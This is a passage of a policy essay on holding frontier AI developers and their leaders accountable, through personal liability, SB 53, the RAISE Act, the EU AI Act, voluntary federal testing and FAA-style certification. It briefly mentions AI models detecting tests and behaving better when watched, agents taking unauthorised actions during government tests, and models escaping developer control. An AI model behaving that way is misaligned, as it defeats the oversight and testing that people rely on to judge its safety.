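Britain took a different approach after the financial crisis of 2008. Under its Senior Managers Regime, which has applied to banks since 2016, a regulator must approve people before they take the most senior jobs. Each manager has a written statement of duties, so the bank cannot claim that nobody was in charge of, say, its computer systems. If the bank breaks a rule in that area, regulators can ban the manager from the industry or impose a fine that the bank can't pay for her. To do either, they must prove that she did not take reasonable steps to prevent the breach.

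One case under the regime closely resembles a release decision. In April 2018 the British bank TSB moved its customers to a new computer system. The system failed, and many customers lost access to their accounts. The Prudential Regulation Authority, one of the regime's two regulators, found that TSB's chief information officer, Carlos Abarca, had not properly checked that the main supplier was ready. In 2023 it fined him £81,620. TSB's fine was £48.65 million, almost 600 times as much. Regulators did not fine the chief executive, who had resigned.

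The authority reported in 2020 that about 95% of the firms it surveyed thought the regime had improved individuals' behaviour. But banks are likely to give their own regulator favourable answers, and such a survey can't show whether they took fewer bad risks. Regulators have fined very few senior managers, perhaps because managers have become more careful or because cases are hard to prove. The written duties may be more useful than the fines, because a manager who knows she is responsible for a problem has a reason to ask about it.

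Such a regime would have required OpenAI to have one approved person responsible for monitoring tests and another for disclosing incidents. The second would have had to explain why OpenAI took 29 days to tell Australia about the Medicare breach. Altman would also have needed approval, which would presumably have involved considering the sworn testimony about his honesty. Anthropic already assigns a named duty of this kind to its Responsible Scaling Officer, but it chooses the officer itself. The regime also depends on a regulator with the power to investigate and punish, and America has no such regulator for frontier AI.

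### Should leaders face personal penalties?

In October 2026 the entrepreneur Giorgos Tsetis argued in *No one is personally accountable for AI. This must change* (Tsetis, 2026) that AI leaders should be personally liable. He co-founded Nutrafol, which sells hair growth supplements, and America regulates supplements under the same food law under which Park was convicted. Tsetis writes that the risk of personal liability kept him awake at night and improved his company, because it made him look for dangers that were not on any checklist and want to hear bad news early. He would not punish every failure, but he wants consequences for leaders who knowingly release systems that pose serious risks, who underfund their safety teams or ignore their warnings, or who hide problems from regulators and the public. He leaves open whether the penalties should be civil or criminal.

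Tsetis is more believable because he invests in Anthropic and xAI, and the law he is asking for could slow them down. He exaggerates when he writes that nothing in law yet holds AI leaders personally accountable, since Altman is facing several lawsuits that could do so. He is right that these cases are slow and uncertain.

His proposals differ in how easily a court could apply them. Concealment is the simplest to judge, because a court can compare what an executive knew with what he told people. Underfunding a safety team is harder to judge, because nobody has defined adequate funding. A ban on knowingly releasing a risky system could apply to every frontier developer, since they all say their models carry serious risks. Violations would be easiest to prove against the developers that describe those risks most frankly, as Anthropic did in its August Risk Report. Legislators who want more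 such admissions should penalise leaders for failing to take reasonable precautions, not for acknowledging a danger.

Penalties that depend on what a leader knew can also encourage him to avoid finding out. He might ask for oral briefings, or hint that nobody should email him about monitoring. American food law avoids this problem by holding executives responsible for whatever they had the power to prevent, though this sometimes means convicting someone who honestly relied on his staff. A milder rule would require safety staff to send their objections to the board in writing, which would make it harder to claim ignorance.

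A company might also respond to a personal liability law by making someone other than its leader the scapegoat. If Altman designated someone else to decide on a release, that person could take the blame while Altman kept the influence. Abarca's case shows that a specialist can be fined. A law could prevent this by making the chief executive responsible for every major release, whoever signs it.

Careful people might also refuse jobs that carry personal liability. In 2014, while Britain was planning its regime, two directors of HSBC's British bank were reportedly ready to leave over the proposed penalties. The government later dropped a plan to make managers prove that they had acted properly. A cautious safety officer at Anthropic or OpenAI would think hard before accepting liability for a model she could not stop, whereas an overconfident one might not worry. Anyone who can be punished for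 a release should therefore have the power to block it.

The largest harms are the hardest to deter because a court can't take more than a leader owns. Suppose a founder worth $5 billion would gain $100 million by launching a model without a final safety test, and skipping the test adds a 1 in 1,000 chance of a disaster that costs $1 trillion. The expected harm is $1 billion, ten times his gain. Even if a court were certain to take everything he owned after a disaster, his expected loss would be only $5 million, so a founder who cared only about money would skip the test and launch. No penalty would deter a founder who was sure his model was safe, because he wouldn't expect to face it.

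A penalty for skipping the test works better because it can be imposed before a disaster. If inspectors caught half of all violations, any fine above $200 million would make this founder's expected loss larger than his gain. The penalty would also deter an overconfident founder, because he would know he was skipping the test even if he doubted that his model would kill anyone. Someone has to write the rule and inspect companies, which a court can't do when it hears a lawsuit after the fact.

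Mowshowitz quotes a passage from Dario Amodei's November essay arguing that AI regulation should not weaken existing liability, and that a company should pay for harm it causes by failing to take reasonable care, even if it has complied with every AI law. Amodei also rejects the view that liability alone can ensure safety. Mowshowitz agrees on both points. Amodei's position is generous for a chief executive, since many industries ask for protection from lawsuits in return for accepting regulation. But the passage is about companies, so a legislature that followed it would preserve the existing ways to hold Amodei and Altman personally liable without adding a new one.

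## Should a government be able to stop a release?

A government should be able to stop a release that could kill many people, as long as competent testers have examined the model and a court can quickly overrule the officials. The European Union already has this kind of power over models sold there. In the United States, officials test a new model before release only if its developer agrees, and the developer can release it without any agency's approval. The threat of lawsuits and penalties can make leaders more careful, but a court can't recall a model that criminals have already copied.

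### What developers must do now

Three laws matter most to frontier developers: California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the EU's AI Act. The RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027. All three laws identify the most capable models partly by the number of calculations used to train them. The EU also has a voluntary Code of Practice, which sets out one way to comply with its Act. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the code, xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused to sign.

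| Law | Who is covered | What they must publish or report | Maximum penalty | Can an authority block a model? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | Developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ calculations, with extra duties if annual revenue exceeds $500 million | A safety framework, a report on each new model, summaries of the risks from internal use, and serious incidents within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | $1 million per violation | No |
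| RAISE Act | Much the same developers | Similar documents, and serious incidents within 72 hours | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for later ones | No |
| EU AI Act and Code of Practice | Companies that offer general-purpose models in the EU, with extra duties above 10²⁵ calculations | Risk assessments, test results and serious incidents; the code adds a safety framework, a report on each model and deadlines of 2 to 15 days for incidents | 3% of worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher | Yes, the European Commission can restrict, withdraw or recall it |

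For a company with annual revenue of $50 billion, the European maximum is $1.5 billion, or 1,500 times California's maximum for one violation.

SB 53 mostly requires companies to describe dangers, not to avoid them. A developer could truthfully report that its model might help terrorists and release the model the same day. A developer must follow its published safety framework, but it can rewrite the framework if it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days. The law also defines a serious incident narrowly. Most kinds involve death or injury, so the 15-day reporting deadline probably didn't apply to OpenAI's breach of the Australian Medicare portal.

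Both states have considered going further. In 2024 California's legislature passed SB 1047, which would have banned releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Elon Musk supported the bill, while OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed it. After winning some changes, Anthropic said the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs. The governor vetoed the bill. New York's legislature put a similar ban in the RAISE Act in 2025, but the state removed it in later amendments.

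The European Commission has been able to use its powers over these models only since August 2026. It doesn't approve models in advance. Companies that signed the code normally send it a safety report before they start selling a model in Europe, but they don't have to wait for a reply. The Commission can later order a company to withdraw the model from the European market. That would seriously hurt most developers, but it would not stop sales in America. The Act also generally doesn't cover a model that a company uses only inside its own offices in California.

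### Testing by the American government

President Biden's 2023 order on AI required developers of the most powerful models to share their safety test results with the government. President Trump revoked it on his first day back in office. On June 2, 2026, he signed an order that created a voluntary pre-release review of "covered frontier models", according to PPC Land's *Trump signs AI order reviving the safety review he abolished*.

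The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department, tests AI models for the government. In May, several developers agreed to give CAISI early access to their models, according to the accounting firm EY. Under a framework that officials completed by early August, Meta, Anthropic, Google and OpenAI let the government test a model for up to 30 days before its public release. The company then decides what to do about the results.

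Voluntary review is still useful. Government testers, unlike private evaluators, can draw on secret knowledge of weapons. A leader who ignored a written warning from the testers would also find it hard to claim in court that he had taken reasonable care. But a leader could still refuse the test or release the model despite a warning, and he would be most tempted to do so when a rival was about to release a better one.

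### What the six executives signed

On September 29, Trump and six executives signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, named after the president's preferred term for AI. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) lists the executives as Amodei of Anthropic, Musk of SpaceXAI, Zuckerberg of Meta, Pichai of Google, Brockman of OpenAI and Jensen Huang of the chip maker Nvidia. Sam Altman was giving the main speech at OpenAI's developer conference that day.

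Under the first of the accord's four layers of control, companies should monitor their models' abilities and alignment during training and use, and make sure the models don't "hack or access technical systems in unintended ways" (quoted in Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety*, 2026). OpenAI would have failed this requirement when it ran hacking tests without proper monitoring. Deutscher's *Prominent tech CEOs sign voluntary White House AI safety accord* (2026) points out that the leading developers already had such controls, which did not always work.

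Second, each company should have an internal team that checks whether the controls work and makes sure someone fixes any faults. This could be a real change for some developers. Stelling and colleagues graded 12 developers, and seven scored zero on internal audit.

Third, an independent auditor or evaluator should check the controls too. The accord does not specify who chooses the auditor, who pays, or whether the public will see the findings. Anthropic and OpenAI have since brought in evaluators on terms the companies set.

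The fourth layer is an independent committee of the board, which should receive reports from everyone else and make sure the company fixes the problems they find. OpenAI and Anthropic already had board committees for safety. At SpaceX, Musk's votes are enough to elect every director, so the members of any such committee would need his continued support.

The signatories also promised to meet regularly to agree on standards, and accepted that "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations". Until that happens, only publicity enforces the accord. It states no consequences for a company that ignores it, according to The News International's *Can Trump's voluntary AI safety agreement be enforced?* (2026). Trump called the accord "morally binding" and praised the companies' "tremendous self-policing". According to Basu's *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating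 ambition* (2026), David Sacks, who advises Trump on AI, wrote that the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety. Amodei told reporters that the accord was only "a start".

Sacks was right in one sense of the word, because the executives publicly accepted duties, some of them more specific than their companies' own rules. But they did not become accountable to anyone, because no outsider gained the right to question or penalize them. The accord also doesn't require a company to delay a model when an auditor finds that its controls don't work. Amodei's description is therefore more accurate, especially since he signed the accord and then asked for a law.

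### Could the Federal Trade Commission do it?

Lina Khan, who chaired the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) from 2021 to 2025, argued in The New York Times in 2023 that existing law already covered many of AI's harms, including fraud, collusion and discrimination. The FTC can act against deceptive or unfair business practices. A practice is unfair if it is likely to cause substantial injury that consumers can't reasonably avoid and that its benefits don't outweigh. If the FTC has reason to believe a company is about to engage in such a practice, it can ask a federal court to stop the company.

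The commission has used these powers to restrict a company's use of software. In December 2023, under Khan, it accused the pharmacy chain Rite Aid of using facial recognition that wrongly flagged customers as shoplifters. Rite Aid agreed not to use the technology for surveillance for five years.

The FTC's powers would work best against a leader who broke a public promise. If a company signed the accord and told its customers that outsiders had audited its controls, but never hired an auditor, the FTC could accuse it of deception without proving that its model was dangerous. The FTC would find it much harder to stop a company that openly admitted the danger, because it would have to prove likely injury from a model that few people had used, and it has no staff of AI testers to supply the evidence. Khan's approach requires no new law, but it suits false claims and known harms better than a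 new model that might cause a catastrophe.

### How Amodei's proposals changed

Amodei wrote in June that transparency laws were the right approach while the risks were unclear, but that Claude Mythos Preview's ability to find security flaws showed it was time for binding rules. He proposed compulsory testing by a qualified third party for four dangers: hacking, biological weapons, loss of control over AI, and automated research that could make the other three worse. His proposal would let the government block a model that failed or order the company to withdraw it.

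Anthropic published a more detailed framework at the same time. According to The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook*, the framework covered only developers that trained models with more than 10²⁵ calculations and either earned over $500 million a year from AI or spent over $1 billion a year on AI research. Each developer would hire an evaluator with no financial ties to it. Anthropic suggested a system for rating and assigning evaluators, to stop developers from choosing the most lenient one. It wanted Congress to override state laws only if the federal rules were at least as strict.

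In October, Politico published a much weaker draft bill that Anthropic had been showing to congressional offices. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026) explains that the government could block a model only if it posed a foreseeable, imminent risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people or causing more than $1 billion in damage. The risk had to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. Developers could pay their own evaluators as long as the payment didn't depend on the results.

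According to *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* (Hashim, 2026), the Commerce Department would also have had to persuade a federal court to block a model. The judge would not have had to defer to the department or the evaluators, and would have had to consider the harm that blocking the model would do to the developer, its users and the public. The draft made Nathan Calvin of Encode "viscerally angry", and he noted that it did not tell the judge to consider the harm of leaving the model on sale. It would also have overridden state laws on frontier AI and kept state courts from suspending a model because of catastrophic risk. Hashim concludes that the draft would arguably have made a dangerous model harder to stop than it is today.

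The word "imminent" could have made the power almost useless. Suppose testers think a model has a 2% chance of helping someone start an epidemic that kills 100,000 people. The expected toll is 2,000 deaths, 40 times the draft's threshold. But there is a 98% chance nothing happens, so a judge could reasonably decide the risk isn't imminent. A better law would let the judge weigh a disaster's size as well as its likelihood.

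Anthropic's head of federal affairs, Anthony Cimino, said policymakers had asked the company to put its June proposals into legislative language, and that the draft left out some things the company wanted. He admitted that the wording on state laws was imprecise and said Anthropic would revise it. Mowshowitz (2026) replies in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* that a company's opening offer shows what compromise it would accept. Congress also had a stronger bill to work from, the FRONTIER Act, which two House members introduced in July. It would set standards for evaluators and license them, whereas Anthropic's draft let them certify themselves.

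In his November essay, Amodei asked for much more, listing five principles: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, a speed limit on AI that improves AI, and pacing. Parekh explains that a company would have to assess the risks whenever it began training a frontier model or using it internally, not just before release. The government or a licensed tester could block internal training as well as a release. Under the pacing principle, a company could not go ahead with a model that passed certain levels of ability unless safety and security had improved to match. States could add stricter rules.

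The speed limit would make every frontier developer wait longer than Anthropic's 14 days before using a new model to build the next one. Anthropic had a reason to raise this in November because it had said a few weeks earlier that it met its own threshold for AI dramatically speeding up its research (Constantin, 2026, *Anthropic’s next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit*).

As written, the November principles correct the draft's worst faults. Few chief executives ask for the government to have the power to stop their own company's research. But the essay is an outline, and the hard choices are in details such as how strong the evidence must be and who carries the burden of proof. Legislators should therefore judge Anthropic by the next bill it supports.

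### Should Congress ban superintelligence instead?

In September 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act. Reason magazine's *Bernie Sanders' 'Superintelligence' Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI* (2026) reports that the bill would outlaw superintelligent AI and any system with certain "precursor" traits, pause advanced AI development and create a Department of Artificial Intelligence. The bill has not become law. In November Casar said a narrower ban, on recursive self-improvement, was a priority for the next Congress.

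The case for a ban depends on whether people can test the safety of an AI much smarter than they are. If no test could show that such an AI was safe, an approval process would either reject every application or approve some by guesswork, and a ban would be more honest. If researchers can learn to test it, a permanent ban would give up medical and scientific advances that might save many lives. Nobody has shown that such tests are possible, which is a good reason to put the burden of proof on developers.

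The practical problem is that a list of precursor traits broad enough to catch a dangerous system early may also cover products that millions of people already use, which is the complaint in Reason's headline. Casar's narrower version would prohibit AI from building its successors. It is easier to defend because it applies to an activity inside a handful of companies. It is also close to what Amodei wants, which is to make companies wait between one generation and the next.

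### Should AI models be certified like aircraft?

Amodei's model for a regulator is the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA). A company that designs a new airliner first agrees with the FAA on which safety standards apply. If the design has features that the standards don't cover, the FAA writes special conditions for them. The company then uses calculations, laboratory tests and test flights, which also need the FAA's permission, to show that the design meets each standard.

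If the FAA is satisfied, it issues a type certificate for the design. It separately approves the factory's production system, and each aircraft needs its own certificate before it can carry passengers. The FAA can later order repairs or ground every aircraft of that type.

Safety standards for aircraft are demanding and often numerical. A failure that would destroy the aircraft must be "extremely improbable", which engineers usually take to mean less than one chance in a billion per hour of flight. A fleet that flew 10 million hours a year would suffer a given failure of this kind no more than about once a century. Engineers can estimate such odds because they know how metal cracks and have decades of crash investigations to learn from. No developer can make a comparable calculation for a model. Unlike a wing, a model can also detect that it is being tested and behave better than usual.

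An AI regulator would also have to work faster than the FAA, which can take five to nine years to certify a new type of aircraft. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September and GPT-6.2 Astra in November. A regulator would need to finish in weeks, so it would have to begin testing during training.

The FAA can ground aircraft because it knows where they are. Grounding would not work for a model whose weights people had already downloaded, so the government should demand the strongest evidence of safety before a company publishes weights.

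The comparison with aviation is stronger on one point than critics might expect, because aviation regulators also control experimental flights. Amodei's November proposal would similarly let officials stop dangerous training and internal use, whereas a check just before release would have missed the Hugging Face attack.

A government certificate can also make the public trust a product that the regulator doesn't understand. The FAA let Boeing's own employees do much of the certification of the 737 MAX, and Boeing did not properly explain changes to the software that later contributed to two crashes. After the second crash, in March 2019, China grounded the aircraft two days before the United States did.

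### Would the largest companies write the rules?

In 1971 the economist George Stigler argued that industries usually obtain regulation for their own benefit, which economists call regulatory capture. One of his examples was the Civil Aeronautics Board, which controlled American air routes and had allowed no new major airline since its creation in 1938. An AI regulator should decide only whether a release is safe, as the FAA does for aircraft, and not who can compete, as the board did.

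Anthropic's June framework would do little to keep out small rivals, because it would apply only to companies with very large revenues or research budgets. The October draft shows another kind of capture, in which a large company gets weak federal rules that prevent states from passing stronger ones. The draft would not have let the Commerce Department set standards for evaluators or define a safe model. Nat Purser of AVERI, an organisation that works on AI auditing, told Hashim that a law that overrides many state safety laws should at least create a federal system "that can evolve in time".

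Leaders also try to influence who writes the laws. Greg Brockman helped fund Leading the Future, a political group that started in 2025 with more than $100 million and opposes strict AI laws. In 2026, Anthropic gave $20 million to a group that supports safety rules. Legislators need the companies' technical knowledge, but they can get it in public hearings, where rivals and critics can challenge it, rather than from a confidential draft.

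### Who would be competent to judge a model?

Governments struggle to hire people who could earn several times as much at the companies they would examine. Amodei would let the government license private testers instead. This solves the hiring problem only if developers can't choose their own testers. Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal research group, warned that under the October draft, auditors would compete to offer "the least bothersome audits available at the lowest possible price point".

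The government could remove most of that incentive by collecting a fee from every frontier developer, paying the testers itself, and assigning a tester to each model so that strict testers didn't lose business. It would still need some experts of its own to notice poor testing. Britain's AI Security Institute shows that a government can build a capable testing team, although agents also took unauthorised actions during its tests.

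Officials don't need to know as much as a developer if the developer has to prove that its model is safe to release. An examiner who can't build a model can still ask for the raw results, notice that a test is missing and refuse permission until the company runs it.

### Could a president misuse the power?

The most serious objection is that a president could use the power to stop releases against companies he dislikes. In February 2026 Anthropic refused to let the military use Claude for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. Trump told federal agencies to stop using its products, and the Defense Department labelled it a supply chain risk, a label the government normally gives to companies linked to foreign adversaries. In March a federal judge in California temporarily blocked these measures and found that they were probably illegal retaliation for the company's public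 criticism.

That dispute had nothing to do with whether Claude was safe to release. But if the administration could also have delayed Anthropic's next model, its threat would have been far stronger, and it could have called the delay a safety measure. Hashim thinks the company that wrote the October draft was trying to protect itself from such treatment. Sacks, on the other side, had a similar fear. In May he reportedly warned Trump that even voluntary review could become a licensing system for a future administration to abuse.

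Making the regulator formally independent may not be enough. The FTC was supposed to be independent, but Trump dismissed its two Democratic commissioners in March 2025. A better safeguard is to divide the decision. An agency could impose a short stop, perhaps two weeks, but only after an assigned tester reported a specific danger. To extend the stop, the agency would have to convince a judge, who would weigh the danger of releasing the model against the harm of delay. A president could not start this process alone, and the initial stop would keep the company from launching before the judge ruled.

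A president could also abuse the power by choosing not to use it, for example by leaving a friend's dangerous model on the market while strictly enforcing the law against a critic's. This is a strong reason to let states keep their own safety laws and to preserve ordinary lawsuits, so that states and courts can still act against a company the president favours.

### Would foreign rivals benefit?

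Competition with China was one reason for Washington's caution. EY notes that the White House shelved an earlier version of the June order because officials and companies feared it would hurt innovation, and Trump said he didn't want to get in the way of America's lead over China.

A review before release reduces that lead less than people often assume, because the company can keep training its next model while the government tests the finished one. A 30-day test loses the company a month of sales but sets its researchers back little, unless the rule also covers internal use. Blocking training reduces the lead much more, so officials should need stronger evidence to do it.

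A power to stop releases would also apply to foreign companies that sell models in America, just as the EU's applies to American companies. It would not stop Americans from downloading a dangerous model whose weights a Chinese company had published, which is a good reason to seek an agreement with China on publishing weights. Stopping American companies from releasing equally dangerous models would still be worthwhile, because if attackers had to wait months for a Chinese equivalent, hospitals and banks would have time to repair the flaws it would exploit.
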